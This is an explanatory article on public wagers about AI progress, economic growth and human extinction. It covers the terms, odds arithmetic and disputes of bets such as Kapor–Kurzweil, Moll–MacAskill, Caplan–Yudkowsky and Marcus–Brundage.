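# Public bets on the future of AI: terms, disputes and outcomes

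## Why people bet on AI claims, and how a public bet works

A public bet on artificial intelligence (AI) is a wager between named people who publish its terms before anyone knows the outcome. The subject may be a program's score in an exam, the growth rate of an economy or human survival. Since 2017, economists, forecasters, writers on AI risk and critics of the AI industry have made such bets, often after an argument in which one person gave a date or probability that another thought absurd.

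People were betting on scientific claims long before AI existed. *Wanna Bet?* (Baer, Baker and colleagues, 2002) traces scientific wagers back to 1600, when Johannes Kepler bet a rival astronomer that he could derive the orbit of Mars in eight days, but took five years. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet Julian Simon, a critic of environmentalism, that the prices of five metals would rise over ten years. The prices fell, and Simon won.

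Each party to a bet has a stake, which they pay to the winner or to charity if they lose. The resolution criterion is the written test that decides who has won, and a judge, who is sometimes one of the bettors, applies it. Until somebody accepts the bet, it is only an offer and binds only the person who made it.

A few names recur in the AI bets:

- Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, is the best-known advocate of betting on one's beliefs.
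- Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, has a bet with Caplan on the end of the world.
- Matthew Barnett, a forecaster who expects AI to speed up growth enormously, has a bet with Caplan on AI exam results, which Caplan, in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, says he will probably lose.
- Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has also bet against Caplan on growth.
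- Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI companies, has offered Elon Musk bets on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do).
- William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of the effective altruism movement, and Benjamin Moll, a macroeconomist, are on opposite sides of the largest bet in this section.

### The betting norm

Caplan once thought that only fools bet, until his colleague Robin Hanson changed his mind. In Econlib's *The most profound way I changed my mind* (2016), Caplan called intellectuals who refuse to bet "tricksters, frauds, phonies, eels, and blowhards". His considered position, in Econlib's *Bets beat the market epistemically*, is that one win proves little but a long run of wins is strong evidence of good judgement. He also argues that betting makes people state their claims clearly and gives them more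 to lose by being wrong. He still holds that people who never bet know, deep down, that they don't know what they are talking about.

The slogan "a bet is a tax on bullshit" comes from the title of a 2012 post by the economist Alex Tabarrok on the blog Marginal Revolution, *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit*. The election forecaster Nate Silver had offered a critic a bet on Barack Obama's re-election, and the public editor of the *New York Times*, which carried Silver's blog, objected that the bet would make him look partisan. Tabarrok replied that Silver could let a coin decide which side he took, because an honest forecaster should be willing to take either side at the odds his model gave, which were between 3 and 4 to 1.

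The "tax" comes from that willingness. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if some event happens. A pundit who announces a 90 percent chance and must trade at that figure has to pay 90 cents for the ticket. If he really believes the chance is 90 percent, he expects to break even, but if he privately believes it is 60 percent, he expects to lose 30 cents on each ticket.

Caplan's own record is the usual example. He reported on Econlib that he had won 20 bets out of 20, and the statistician Andrew Gelman's post *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment* gives a later count of 23 out of 23. The economist Scott Sumner, writing at Econlib in 2024, observed that many of the bets were lopsided and that Caplan's opponents had often taken foolish positions. Someone who accepts only bets with a 95 percent chance of success will win 20 straight about 36 percent of the time, compared with about one time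 in a million for fair coin tosses. The streak is therefore better evidence that Caplan can spot an overconfident opponent than that he can forecast hard questions. Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024) quotes him predicting that he will "almost surely" lose eventually.

### Two forerunners

In August 1968 David Levy, then the Scottish chess champion, beat the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy in a game at a conference party in Edinburgh. McCarthy said that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy bet him £500 that none would, and their host, Donald Michie, took half of the bet, according to Levy and Newborn's *The Levy Bet* (1982). Two more researchers, Seymour Papert and Edward Kozdrowicki, joined later. Levy won the bet in Toronto in 1978 by beating CHESS 4.7, which ran on a mainframe, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*.

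Three of the four losers paid promptly. Kozdrowicki had still not paid in February 1979, when Levy complained of unanswered requests in a letter reprinted in the Chess Programming Wiki's *David Levy*. Levy won a second, five-year bet in 1984 and then lost 0–4 to the program Deep Thought in 1989. McCarthy's side would have won if the limit had been twenty-one years instead of ten.

Levy's side bets on a single chess ending, rook and pawn against rook, also depended on the deadline. In 1974 he bet one team of programmers $100 that they could not make a computer play the ending perfectly within a year, and they paid him without having started. In 1977 he made much the same bet with the Soviet programmer Vladimir Arlazarov, staking a case of Scotch against a case of vodka, with a leading endgame expert as arbiter. Levy lost that bet about a year later and owed Arlazarov the Scotch.

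The bet between Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil is still open. In *Bet 1* (2002), the first entry in the Long Bets registry, Kapor predicts that no machine will have passed the Turing test by 2029. In that test, a judge converses by text with people and a machine and tries to pick out the machine. Kapor argued that most human knowledge is tacit and bodily, so a computer could not learn it from books. Kurzweil argued that exponential growth in computing and reverse engineering of the brain would enable a machine to pass. Each staked $10,000, and the winner's chosen charity gets the money.

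Alan Turing did not specify how long the conversation in his test should last or how skilled the judge should be. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules the bettors added. In each trial, each of three judges interviews the computer and three human "foils" for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours. A session has at least three trials. The computer must convince two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the foils. A three-person committee runs the session, with one member for each bettor and a third whom those two choose.

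People claimed that a program had passed the Turing test long before the bet's deadline. In 2014 some credited a chatbot called Eugene Goostman with a pass, but *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) records that Kurzweil found it lacking, even though he stood to gain from a pass. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes experiments that produced a stronger candidate. Participants chatted with a person and a language model at the same time and then chose which one they thought was human. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when the researchers had instructed it to play a human character, and 36 percent of the time without that instruction. Rao's *AI has passed the Turing test* (2026) reported this as a pass. The conversations lasted five minutes, or fifteen in a replication, while the bet calls for two hours.

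In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues followed Turing's instructions more closely, and only one participant mistook GPT-4 for a person. That model is now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. Neither experiment can settle the bet, because only a session under the committee's rules counts. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus answering Barnett's question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) put the chance that Kurzweil wins at 85 percent.

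### Reading the odds

Suppose a bettor risks an amount A to win an amount B, and believes that the event has probability p. The expected gain is what the bettor wins times the chance of winning, minus what the bettor loses times the chance of losing:

pB − (1 − p)A

The bettor's expected profit is zero when p = A/(A + B), the break-even probability. The bettor expects to profit if p is higher, and the counterparty, who risks B to win A, expects to profit if it is lower.

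Accepting a bet shows the minimum probability a person gives to winning, but not the exact figure. In one of Caplan's bets, Karnofsky stood to win $5,000 and Caplan $1,000, so Karnofsky would break even if his chance of winning was 1/6, or about 17 percent. A reader of Caplan's blog, Bet On It, asked whether this meant that Karnofsky's probability lay between 1/6 and 1/2. The odds imply only the lower limit, since a person who thought the event 80 percent likely would be even happier to take 5 to 1.

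Long Bets allows only even odds, so the break-even point is always 50 percent. Kurzweil could have been 51 percent or 99 percent confident when he accepted his bet in 2002. Someone who thought a pass had a 30 percent chance could have bet only on Kapor's side, as could someone who thought it impossible. Tabarrok's proposal for Silver is far more informative, because if someone is willing to take either side at the same odds, those odds show the probability they assign to the event.

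### The growth bet of August 2026

On 14 August 2026 Moll used the social network X to propose a bet on whether AI would soon cause explosive economic growth. MacAskill replied with terms the same day, and they had a final version within two days. The parties recorded the bet in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). MacAskill bet $10,000 on fast growth, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet $25,000 each, for a total of $60,000. On the other side, Moll bet $40,000 and Andrew Ho bet $200,000.

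The fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per capita (output per person, after inflation) rises at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a year, in any quarter up to the end of 2033. Long-run US growth in this measure has averaged roughly 2 percent a year.

The break-even probability is 60/(60 + 240), or 20 percent. MacAskill risks $10,000 to win $40,000, so he expects to gain $5,000 if he puts the probability at 30 percent and to lose $5,000 if he puts it at 10 percent. Taken at face value, the bet suggests that three of the bettors put the probability above 20 percent and two put it below. Tabarrok, who reprinted the terms in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), thought neither side was bluffing and said he would side with Moll.

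Most of the document deals with ways in which the headline number could mislead.

The peak rule came from Moll. If output per person falls from 100 to 85 in a deep recession and recovers to 98 a year later, it has grown 15.3 percent in a year without a boom. Under the rule, the bettors compare each quarter's output per person with the highest quarterly figure from at least one year earlier. That figure is 100 here, so the rebound does not count.

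MacAskill posted the humans-only clause, which protects his side of the bet. Under the clause, the bettors will divide output by the number of humans, even if official statistics start counting AI systems as part of the population. Counting one AI for every person would halve output per head, so without the clause the figure could collapse even during a boom.

The bet has a rule for close calls because the Bureau of Economic Analysis revises the growth figures it publishes. If a release shows growth between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, the bettors wait for the bureau's third estimate of that quarter before settling. Without this rule, a bettor could pay $240,000 because of a first estimate of 15.1 percent, shortly before the bureau cut it to 14.9. Revisions published after the bettors settle don't change the result.

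All sums are in August 2026 dollars, and the loser adds consumer-price inflation up to the date of payment so that neither side gains or loses from a fall in the value of money. At 3 percent inflation, an unadjusted $40,000 paid in early 2034 would buy only what $32,000 buys in 2026.

If there is a dispute, or the bureau drops the series, the parties will turn to a neutral arbiter, whom they have not named. This is the least precise part of the document, since they would have to agree on an arbiter when they already disagree about the result.

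No third party holds the stakes in escrow. The bet consists of three separate promises, backed only by the parties' reputations: MacAskill bets with Moll, and Albanie and Cohen each bet with Ho. The fast-growth side can collect as soon as a qualifying quarter appears, while Moll and Ho must wait for the last figures in early 2034. If MacAskill wins, Moll gives the $40,000 to a charity working on AI safety or other existential risks. Any other bettor who wins receives cash.

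### Objections to reading beliefs from bets

Many public bets are small. In a 2013 exchange with Tabarrok and Caplan, recorded in Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*, the economist Tyler Cowen compared them to loyalty to a sports team. He said people make them to express something, and the money is too little to discipline anyone. Tabarrok replied that even small bets change what people say in practice, which is one reason prediction markets with small stakes work well. He also thought the larger benefit came earlier, when the parties have to turn a vague attitude into a claim that somebody could check. The growth bet supports this, because within a day of starting to argue, its two sides had to decide what "growth" meant.

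When the stakes are larger, whether a bet is worth taking also depends on the bettor's wealth. Economists often assume that each doubling of a person's wealth is worth the same to that person, however rich they already are. On that assumption, someone with $1 million who risks $25,000 to win $100,000 needs about a 21 percent chance of winning to break even, which is close to the simple formula's result. Someone with $50,000 needs about 39 percent, so a poorer person's refusal is weak evidence of what they believe. Sumner adds that he shares his money with his wife, who would not enjoy seeing him lose thousands of dollars on a bet. Tabarrok suggests a modest stake, but Cowen's complaint then applies again.

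The prize in a bet on an AI boom may be worth less to the bettors if the boom happens. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that explosive growth would push up real interest rates. The usual reasoning is that people who expect to be much richer care less about an extra dollar later. The fast-growth side is paid only if that growth happens. If a dollar is then worth half as much to the bettors, the break-even probability in the Moll–MacAskill bet rises from 20 to 33 percent for both sides. In that case, MacAskill's acceptance would imply more confidence in fast growth than the headline odds suggest, and Moll's would imply less scepticism.

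The economist Noah Smith made the best-known theoretical objection in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013). He argued that the risk of a bet depends on everything else the bettor owns. An investor with a fortune in AI shares might bet against an AI boom as insurance, even at odds he thought slightly unfavourable. Smith himself had made inflation bets with two people and arranged them so that he could not lose.

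Tabarrok accepted the case but said it wasn't typical, since most bets concern events that nobody can trade on anywhere else. Caplan went further in *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation*, published on Bet On It. He wrote that ordinary people keep their decisions in separate mental compartments and hardly ever adjust their investments, so a direct bet on a question is the best guide to what they think about it. He made an exception for sophisticated investors, which matters here because AI bets attract economists and people with money in technology. Shares in AI companies are a partial hedge against the growth bet.

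A bet also attracts attention. Gelman notes that people may bet to make a point or for fun, and that the public hears of some bets and never of others. If taking part is worth V to the bettor, win or lose, the break-even probability falls to (A − V)/(A + B). Publicity worth $5,000 to MacAskill would lower his threshold from 20 percent to 10. But a public loss is embarrassing, and a professional forecaster may well mind the embarrassment more than losing the stake.

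The betting norm burdens well-known people in another way. Eli Dourado, in *Some points on betting*, sympathised with Cowen because his large following must bring him many belligerent challenges. Sumner expected that accepting one bet would bring demands for many more from readers who might never pay. Cowen feared that an obligation to bet would become a tax on ideas. Caplan replied in Bet On It's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* that the tax falls on people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism, and that they can avoid it by retracting the claim.

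Long bets can also tie up money for decades. Long Bets takes both stakes at the start, invests them and keeps half of the growth to cover its costs. The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, guessed that its very conservative fund would return about 3 percent a year. Kapor and Kurzweil each gave up the use of $10,000 for 27 years. The parties to the growth bet keep their money and can invest it until the bet is settled, but they risk not being paid, as Levy did with Kozdrowicki. Albanie and Cohen depend on one man, who would owe them a total of $200,000 if he lost.

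## Betting on the end of the world: who pays first

In most bets, the loser pays after the deadline. Someone who bets that AI will kill everyone by then can only lose money, because if they are right, nobody will be alive to pay or collect.

The prepaid bet avoids this problem by reversing the order of payment. The optimist pays the pessimist at the start, and if the world still exists at the deadline, the pessimist returns the money with a premium. If the world does end, the pessimist has had what Caplan (2026) calls "extra spending money during the Last Days" in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. The optimist now bears the risk that the pessimist will default.

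### Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017

In January 2017 Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100 through PayPal. If AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for US consumer-price inflation. At 3 percent annual inflation, that would be about $294. The bet is still open. Yudkowsky wrote the terms, and Caplan (2017) published them on Econlib.

Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". He would win even if an AI-driven war killed 99 percent of people, or if a takeover left people alive but powerless.

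The world counts as ended only if no biological humans are left on the surface and an AGI outside human control is diverting most of the resources humanity could have used in space to things of little human value. If everyone had happily moved into computers, only the first condition would be met. In an ambiguous case, a third party acceptable to both sides decides, giving the most weight to what has happened to those resources, because Yudkowsky says they are what he actually cares about.

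Caplan also wins if somebody who controlled an AGI set out to end the world in a specific way and succeeded, but not if somebody built an AGI and "turned it loose" because they thought it was a great idea. This distinction doesn't affect any payment, because Caplan could not collect in either case. He noted that he would have offered the same odds on the world ending from any cause.

Under some of the smaller clauses, the bettors count the world as not ended if it looks normal on the day, even though an AI might be deceiving everyone or life might be a simulation. If the consumer price index becomes unusable, they agree on another index. If Yudkowsky dies, his main heir takes on the debt, provided the heir has inherited more than $200 from him.

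Yudkowsky's motive was partly a joke. He required the announcement to mention that he strongly prefers the world not to be destroyed and was trying to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning abilities". In a comment under Caplan's post, he explained that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against the program AlphaGo beating the Go champion Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump being elected. Caplan had kept winning his bets, so Yudkowsky asked to bet him that the world would end.

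Yudkowsky added that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance", which is a good reason not to infer a probability from its odds. But he thought it was telling that, when he imagined what he could get from Caplan's streak of winning bets, survival until 2030 seemed the most he could reasonably hope for.

### Greg Colbourn's bets

Greg Colbourn, an investor who supports the campaign group PauseAI, has taken the pessimist's side in at least three prepaid bets. By 2024 he had spent nearly a year offering them on X. He was willing to bet up to $250,000, but only one person had accepted, for about $30.

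Vasco Grilo then proposed a much larger bet, which *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes in full. Grilo had given 78 percent of his donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but had come to think animal welfare was a better cause. He guessed that the risk of human extinction was about one in ten million a year. Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years away and put the chance of doom at about 90 percent if it arrived. Grilo saw a bet with him as a way to raise money for animals.

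Grilo transferred €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, adjusted for the rise in US consumer prices since April 2024. At 3 percent inflation, the sum would be about €22,300. They must pay in January 2028, either to Grilo or to an organisation he chooses. He prefers an organisation because he would lose 10 percent to tax if he took the money himself. If he cannot choose, the money goes to the last organisation he named. When he published the terms, that was The Humane League, a farm-animal charity. This bet is also open.

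Grilo's criterion is much shorter than Yudkowsky's. Despite the title of his post, it does not mention AI, so any disaster would cancel the debt if it killed Colbourn and all his heirs, but not if even one heir survived.

Grilo also compared the bet with investing the money in shares. He assumed that shares would return 5 percent a year after inflation, which would turn €10,000 into about €12,000 by January 2028. Colbourn had promised him €20,000, so the bet was worth making only if Grilo expected to receive at least 60 percent of that on average. He expected 90 percent. Since he thought extinction almost impossible, nearly all of the missing 10 percent must reflect the chance that Colbourn fails to pay, so Grilo's side of the bet is mainly evidence of how much he trusts Colbourn.

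Colbourn found it hard to guarantee payment. He was willing to put up his house as collateral, but somebody who had consulted a lawyer told him a court probably would not enforce the contract, and escrow would tie up his money. A forum user pointed out that anyone who expects the world to end within four years has good reason to spend everything and worry about the debt later. Colbourn replied that he thought the world was "maybe 60% doomed", and that he blamed the whole problem on people who, for short-term gain, damage what everyone shares.

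Colbourn also has an open bet with Caplan, who announced it on *Bet On It* on 21 April 2026. Caplan paid $250, and Colbourn owes $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. The other terms are the same as in Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky. Caplan called it a much better deal than his first, because he would double his money in less than four years. He thought pessimists should also see it as a better deal for them, since AI had advanced faster than most people expected in 2017.

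### The break-even probability

Suppose the pessimist receives $1 and spends it at once. If the world survives, which has probability 1 − p, the pessimist repays R dollars after T years. At a real interest rate of r (the rate after inflation), a dollar due in T years is worth 1/(1 + r)^T today. The pessimist breaks even when the dollar received equals the expected cost of repayment:

1 = (1 − p)R / (1 + r)^T

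Solving for p gives the break-even probability of doom:

p = 1 − (1 + r)^T / R

A pessimist who thinks doom is more likely than this expects to gain. R is 2 in all three bets below, so they differ only in how long the pessimist keeps the money. The table uses a real interest rate of 2 percent. Its last column gives the yearly growth rate that would double money over the life of the bet.

| Bet | Paid at the start | Due if the world survives, before inflation | Years | Break-even probability | Real interest rate if repaid |
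|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Yudkowsky | $100 | $200 | 13 | 35% | 5.5% |
| Grilo–Colbourn | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.7 | 46% | 21% |
| Caplan–Colbourn | $250 | $500 | 3.7 | 46% | 21% |

Two percent is a reasonable rate here. The ten-year real rate on US government bonds was 2.36 percent on 13 July 2026, compared with a long-term average of 0.99 percent, according to YCharts' *10 Year Real Treasury Rate* (2026). Tipswatch reported a yield of 2.903 percent at an auction in the autumn, the highest in 24 years. At a 3 percent rate, Yudkowsky's break-even probability falls to about 27 percent, while Colbourn's falls only to 44 percent.

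At a real interest rate of 5.5 percent, Yudkowsky's break-even probability is zero, because $100 would grow to $200 in thirteen years anyway. Caplan therefore said he was mainly betting that real rates would stay below 5.5 percent. He thought higher rates very unlikely, but far more likely than doom. Real rates never went above 5 percent in the data that Chow and colleagues examined, but they calculate that a jump in economic growth from 2 to 30 percent a year would raise real rates from 3 to 31 percent. A harmless AI boom could therefore make Caplan's $100 a poor investment even if he won the bet.

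This formula, like the simple one for ordinary bets, assumes that a dollar is worth the same to rich and poor people. The assumption hardly matters for a $100 bet, but it would for a $250,000 bet, because repaying $500,000 could ruin someone of ordinary means.

The threshold also helps explain why Caplan has found so few takers. He remarked that, despite Yudkowsky's "legions of disciples", only Colbourn had tried to make the same bet with him. Someone worried enough to put the chance of extinction by 2030 at 20 percent should still refuse Caplan's 2026 terms. To make the bet fair for that person, Caplan would have to ask for about $336 back instead of $500.

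Yudkowsky had made prepaid bets before, and LessWrong's *Bets registry* lists two with very different odds. In 2008 a user called Unknown paid him $10, and Yudkowsky owes Unknown $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody builds a superintelligent AI without trying to make it friendly and the world survives. Leaving interest aside, he breaks even if the chance of having to pay is 1 percent. This bet therefore suggests much more confidence in doom than the one with Caplan, although the sum he received was tiny.

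In 2012 a user called MixedNuts bet Eliezer Yudkowsky that in 2112 the Earth would still exist in its current form, with most people still biological and still subject to work, disease and old age. MixedNuts put up $100 in return for $200, adjusted for inflation, in 2112 if that proved true. At 2 percent interest, $100 grows to about $724 in a century, so Yudkowsky would come out ahead even if he were certain he would lose the bet. We therefore can't infer anything about his beliefs from his acceptance.

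### The loan objection

In a comment on Caplan's 2017 post, Sumner asked whether the bet was anything more than a loan, since the end of the world would cancel a mortgage too. Robin Hanson had raised a similar problem in 2007, after Yudkowsky proposed a market in which people who expected a late apocalypse would pay gold every year to people who expected an early one, and would get it back with interest if the early date passed. Hanson replied that such bets would just recover ordinary interest rates, and Yudkowsky accepted the point.

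Suppose a pessimist can borrow at a real interest rate of i. If the world survives, each dollar borrowed costs (1 + i)^T to repay, and each dollar received through the bet costs R. If the world ends, neither costs anything. Choosing the loan therefore saves, on average:

(1 − p)[R − (1 + i)^T]

A higher probability of doom shrinks this saving but cannot turn it into a loss. Someone who can borrow freely should choose the cheaper of the bet and the loan, however likely they think doom is. Their pessimism affects only whether they want the money on those terms. The bet with Caplan was better for Yudkowsky than a loan only if a lender would have charged him more than 5.5 percent after inflation. For Colbourn, the figure is 21 percent.

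Zach Stein-Perlman made this objection on Grilo's post. He wrote that Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI and repaid about €15,000 four years later. Another commenter wrote that no beliefs could make the bet rational for Colbourn.

Colbourn answered that he could not get a bank loan because he had no stable income. He could borrow only against his cryptocurrency, at about 10 percent, and the rate might rise above 15. Even at 15 percent, a debt of €10,000 would grow to only about €16,700 by January 2028, compared with about €22,300 under the bet. With the loan, however, he could lose his cryptocurrency if its price fell sharply, because it would be the collateral.

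Colbourn made the bet mainly for publicity. He wanted to show how serious he was and to challenge people who were sure that AI posed no danger soon, which a loan would not have done. He had hoped for an opponent who wanted faster AI development, and thought that betting against another effective altruist sent a weaker signal. One commenter objected to people making money-losing bets for publicity and presenting them as statements of belief. Colbourn denied that he expected to lose. He thought there was a 50 percent chance that he would never have to repay, and he expected his investments to more than double by the time repayment was due.

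Colbourn also wanted to fund PauseAI. He thought a donation in 2024 was worth far more than one twice as large in 2028, because it might help prevent the disaster. On that view (1 + r)^T is greater than 2, so the break-even probability is below zero. He would have taken the bet even if he had thought doom by the end of 2027 impossible, as long as he feared it later. His acceptance is good evidence that he values PauseAI's work, but we can infer little from it about how likely he thought doom was by that date.

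Caplan uses the loan argument against the pessimists. He has never met one who claimed to be "massively borrowing" to enjoy their final years, and he thinks they would obviously borrow heavily if they took their view seriously.

That is too strong. Suppose someone will earn $200,000 in the four years before a deadline and $200,000 in the four years after it, and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the world will end in between. A loan costs 20 percent in total. If every dollar were equally valuable, this person should borrow as much as a bank would lend. If each doubling of spending is equally valuable, the best amount to borrow is about $44,000, because the borrower has a 50 percent chance of surviving and having to live on less while repaying the loan. If the chance of the world ending is 20 percent, the best amount is less than $4,000. Caplan's argument is still a reason for a firm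 pessimist to borrow something, and Colbourn already had a loan against his cryptocurrency when he agreed to bet with Grilo.

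## Writing terms for AGI and for economic change

It is hard to tell whether AGI has arrived or whether AI has transformed the economy, because people use these phrases to mean different things. Anyone who wants to bet on such a claim has to turn it into a test, and the person who made the claim may refuse to be held to that test.

### Marcus's offers to Musk

At the end of May 2022, Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that he expected AGI by 2029. The next day Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet him $100,000 that he was wrong.

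Marcus defined AGI as intelligence that is "flexible and general" and at least about as resourceful and reliable as a human's. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, was happy with the definition, but it is too vague to settle a bet. Marcus therefore proposed five tests, adapted from work with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Musk would win if, in 2029, AI could do at least three of these things:

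- watch a film and explain what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, without just gluing existing code together
- turn any proof from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

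Marcus argued that nobody could call an AI general if it passed only one or two of the tests. In June 2024 he added that a single system had to pass all three. This requirement fits the word "general", but it makes the bet harder for Musk to win.

One objection to the cooking test is that it measures robotics. A program might know everything about cooking but fail because it lacks capable robot hands. Marcus later left physical tasks out of his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, partly so that the result would not depend on unpredictable advances in hardware. The objection matters less for the Musk offer, since Musk could win if AI passed three of the other four tests.

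The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched Marcus's stake, and others raised the pool to $500,000 within days. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, reported that Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, had offered to host the bet beside the one between Kapor and Kurzweil. Musk did not reply. Wadhwa and Marcus wrote that he should take the bet if he believed his forecast, and otherwise admit it was an off-the-cuff hunch.

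Musk's silence is weak evidence of what he believed. His challengers themselves called half a million dollars "chump change" for him, so he had almost nothing to gain from winning and would have looked foolish if he lost. The terms may even have favoured him. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave a 96 percent chance that AI would meet more than two of the older tests before 2030, although the single-system rule could still have let Marcus win.

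In spring 2024 Musk made the bolder guess that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". Marcus offered to bet $1 million that it would not, and a second sceptic, Damion Hankejh, raised the offer to $10 million. Marcus reported that the *Wall Street Journal* had asked Musk's staff about the bet and received no answer.

Marcus wrote that he would not have taken the bet either if he were Musk. He took the forecast to mean that AI would be able to do any intellectual work that any human can do, so he and Hankejh could win by finding one intellectual task that the best people could do and AI could not. Marcus listed fourteen candidates, though some, such as babysitting and riding a mountain bike through a forest, are not obviously intellectual. The larger offer was much worse for Musk than the 2022 terms because he now needed AI to succeed at everything instead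 of at three tasks out of five.

No money was due when 2025 ended, because nobody had accepted the offers. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, an annual review of forecasts, called Musk's prediction "mostly false" but said AI's uneven abilities made it difficult to evaluate. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists it as missed. The same site records that a Google DeepMind model reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which few humans could do. Whether such a system is "smarter than any one human" depends on whether it is judged by its best work or its worst. On Marcus's reading, only the worst counts, so Musk was clearly wrong. Taylor also quotes a newer forecast Musk made in 2025, that AI would be smarter than any human at anything by the end of 2026.

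In a bet with a fixed deadline, someone whose forecast is off by a year loses as much as someone whose forecast is off by a century. A forecaster can therefore lose such a bet and still be a good guide to where AI is heading. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, while AI experts and the public had expected too little. What the leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

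### Marcus and Brundage

Brundage, who had left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years there, agreed to bet with Marcus. They published their terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can do fewer, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

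They kept four of the tests from the first Musk offer, leaving out the cooking, and added six tasks:

- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it
- write short biographies and obituaries as good as those in the *New York Times*, without making anything up
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
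- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize

AI must do the last three tasks with little or no human involvement. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two of the ten, so it must do at least one of these three for him to win, even if it does all of the other seven. One reader commented that the last three were closer to superintelligence than to AGI, and that Marcus had probably got a good deal.

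The judges can count a task as done even if nobody has tried it, provided AI could do it with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Developers may adapt a system to a task to some degree, but ten completely separate systems would not count. Marcus and Brundage must agree on the judges, who will have broad discretion and may take months to decide. They need this discretion because nobody can write an exact test for a book that deserves a Pulitzer, but it also makes the result harder to predict.

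Marcus and Brundage changed the mathematics task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. "Arbitrary proofs" could include one that relies on hundreds of pages of work not yet in computer-checkable form. Under the revised rule, the judges would use proofs whose background is already in libraries of formal mathematics, or that need only limited extra reading. They have not set the limit. The AI must succeed on all 20 papers, which come from different areas of mathematics. A system that handled each paper correctly 97 percent of the time would have only a 54 percent chance of a perfect score.

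Brundage needs a 20/22, or about 91 percent, chance of winning to break even. Marcus needs only 9 percent, though the terms include a warning not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Metaculus forecasters gave Brundage a 17 percent chance in January 2025, which would make the bet a very bad one for him.

Brundage was risking less than it seems, however, because both men pledged to donate their full sums whoever wins, and the winner chooses the charity. If he thinks the two men's charities are equally good, he is risking only his reputation. If he thinks a dollar given to Marcus's charity does 80 percent as much good as a dollar given to his own, losing his $20,000 bet costs him the equivalent of $4,000, and winning gains him $400. The break-even probability is still 91 percent, but the stakes are a fifth of the published ones.

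In 2025 Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year. Taylor judged him right and thought AI could perhaps pass the reading test.

AI has improved a great deal since then. In August 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra reviewed her predictions for the year in *hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence), and some of her evidence is relevant to the bet.

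In June, Anthropic's Fable model finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours. An earlier Claude model had needed months to finish *Pokémon Red*. Both games are old and have plenty of guides online, but the bet is about new games. In the card game *Slay the Spire*, AI agents won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels higher, even with software designed for that game. The judges would have to decide whether such a record counts as mastering the basics.

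The evidence from mathematics is stronger. Several AI systems got perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad, and AI agents settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples that formal proof checkers verified. Converting an existing proof into checkable form should be easier for an AI than finding a new proof and writing it in that form, but the bet requires 20 successes out of 20. The same results might help with the discovery task if the judges accept mathematics, which has no Nobel Prize.

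The writing tasks may be Brundage's biggest problem. Cotra thought AI agents still wrote so poorly that they might be unable to turn their own mathematical results into publishable papers. If AI fails at both the books and the screenplays, it must succeed at every other task on the list for Brundage to win.

### A "normal" economy

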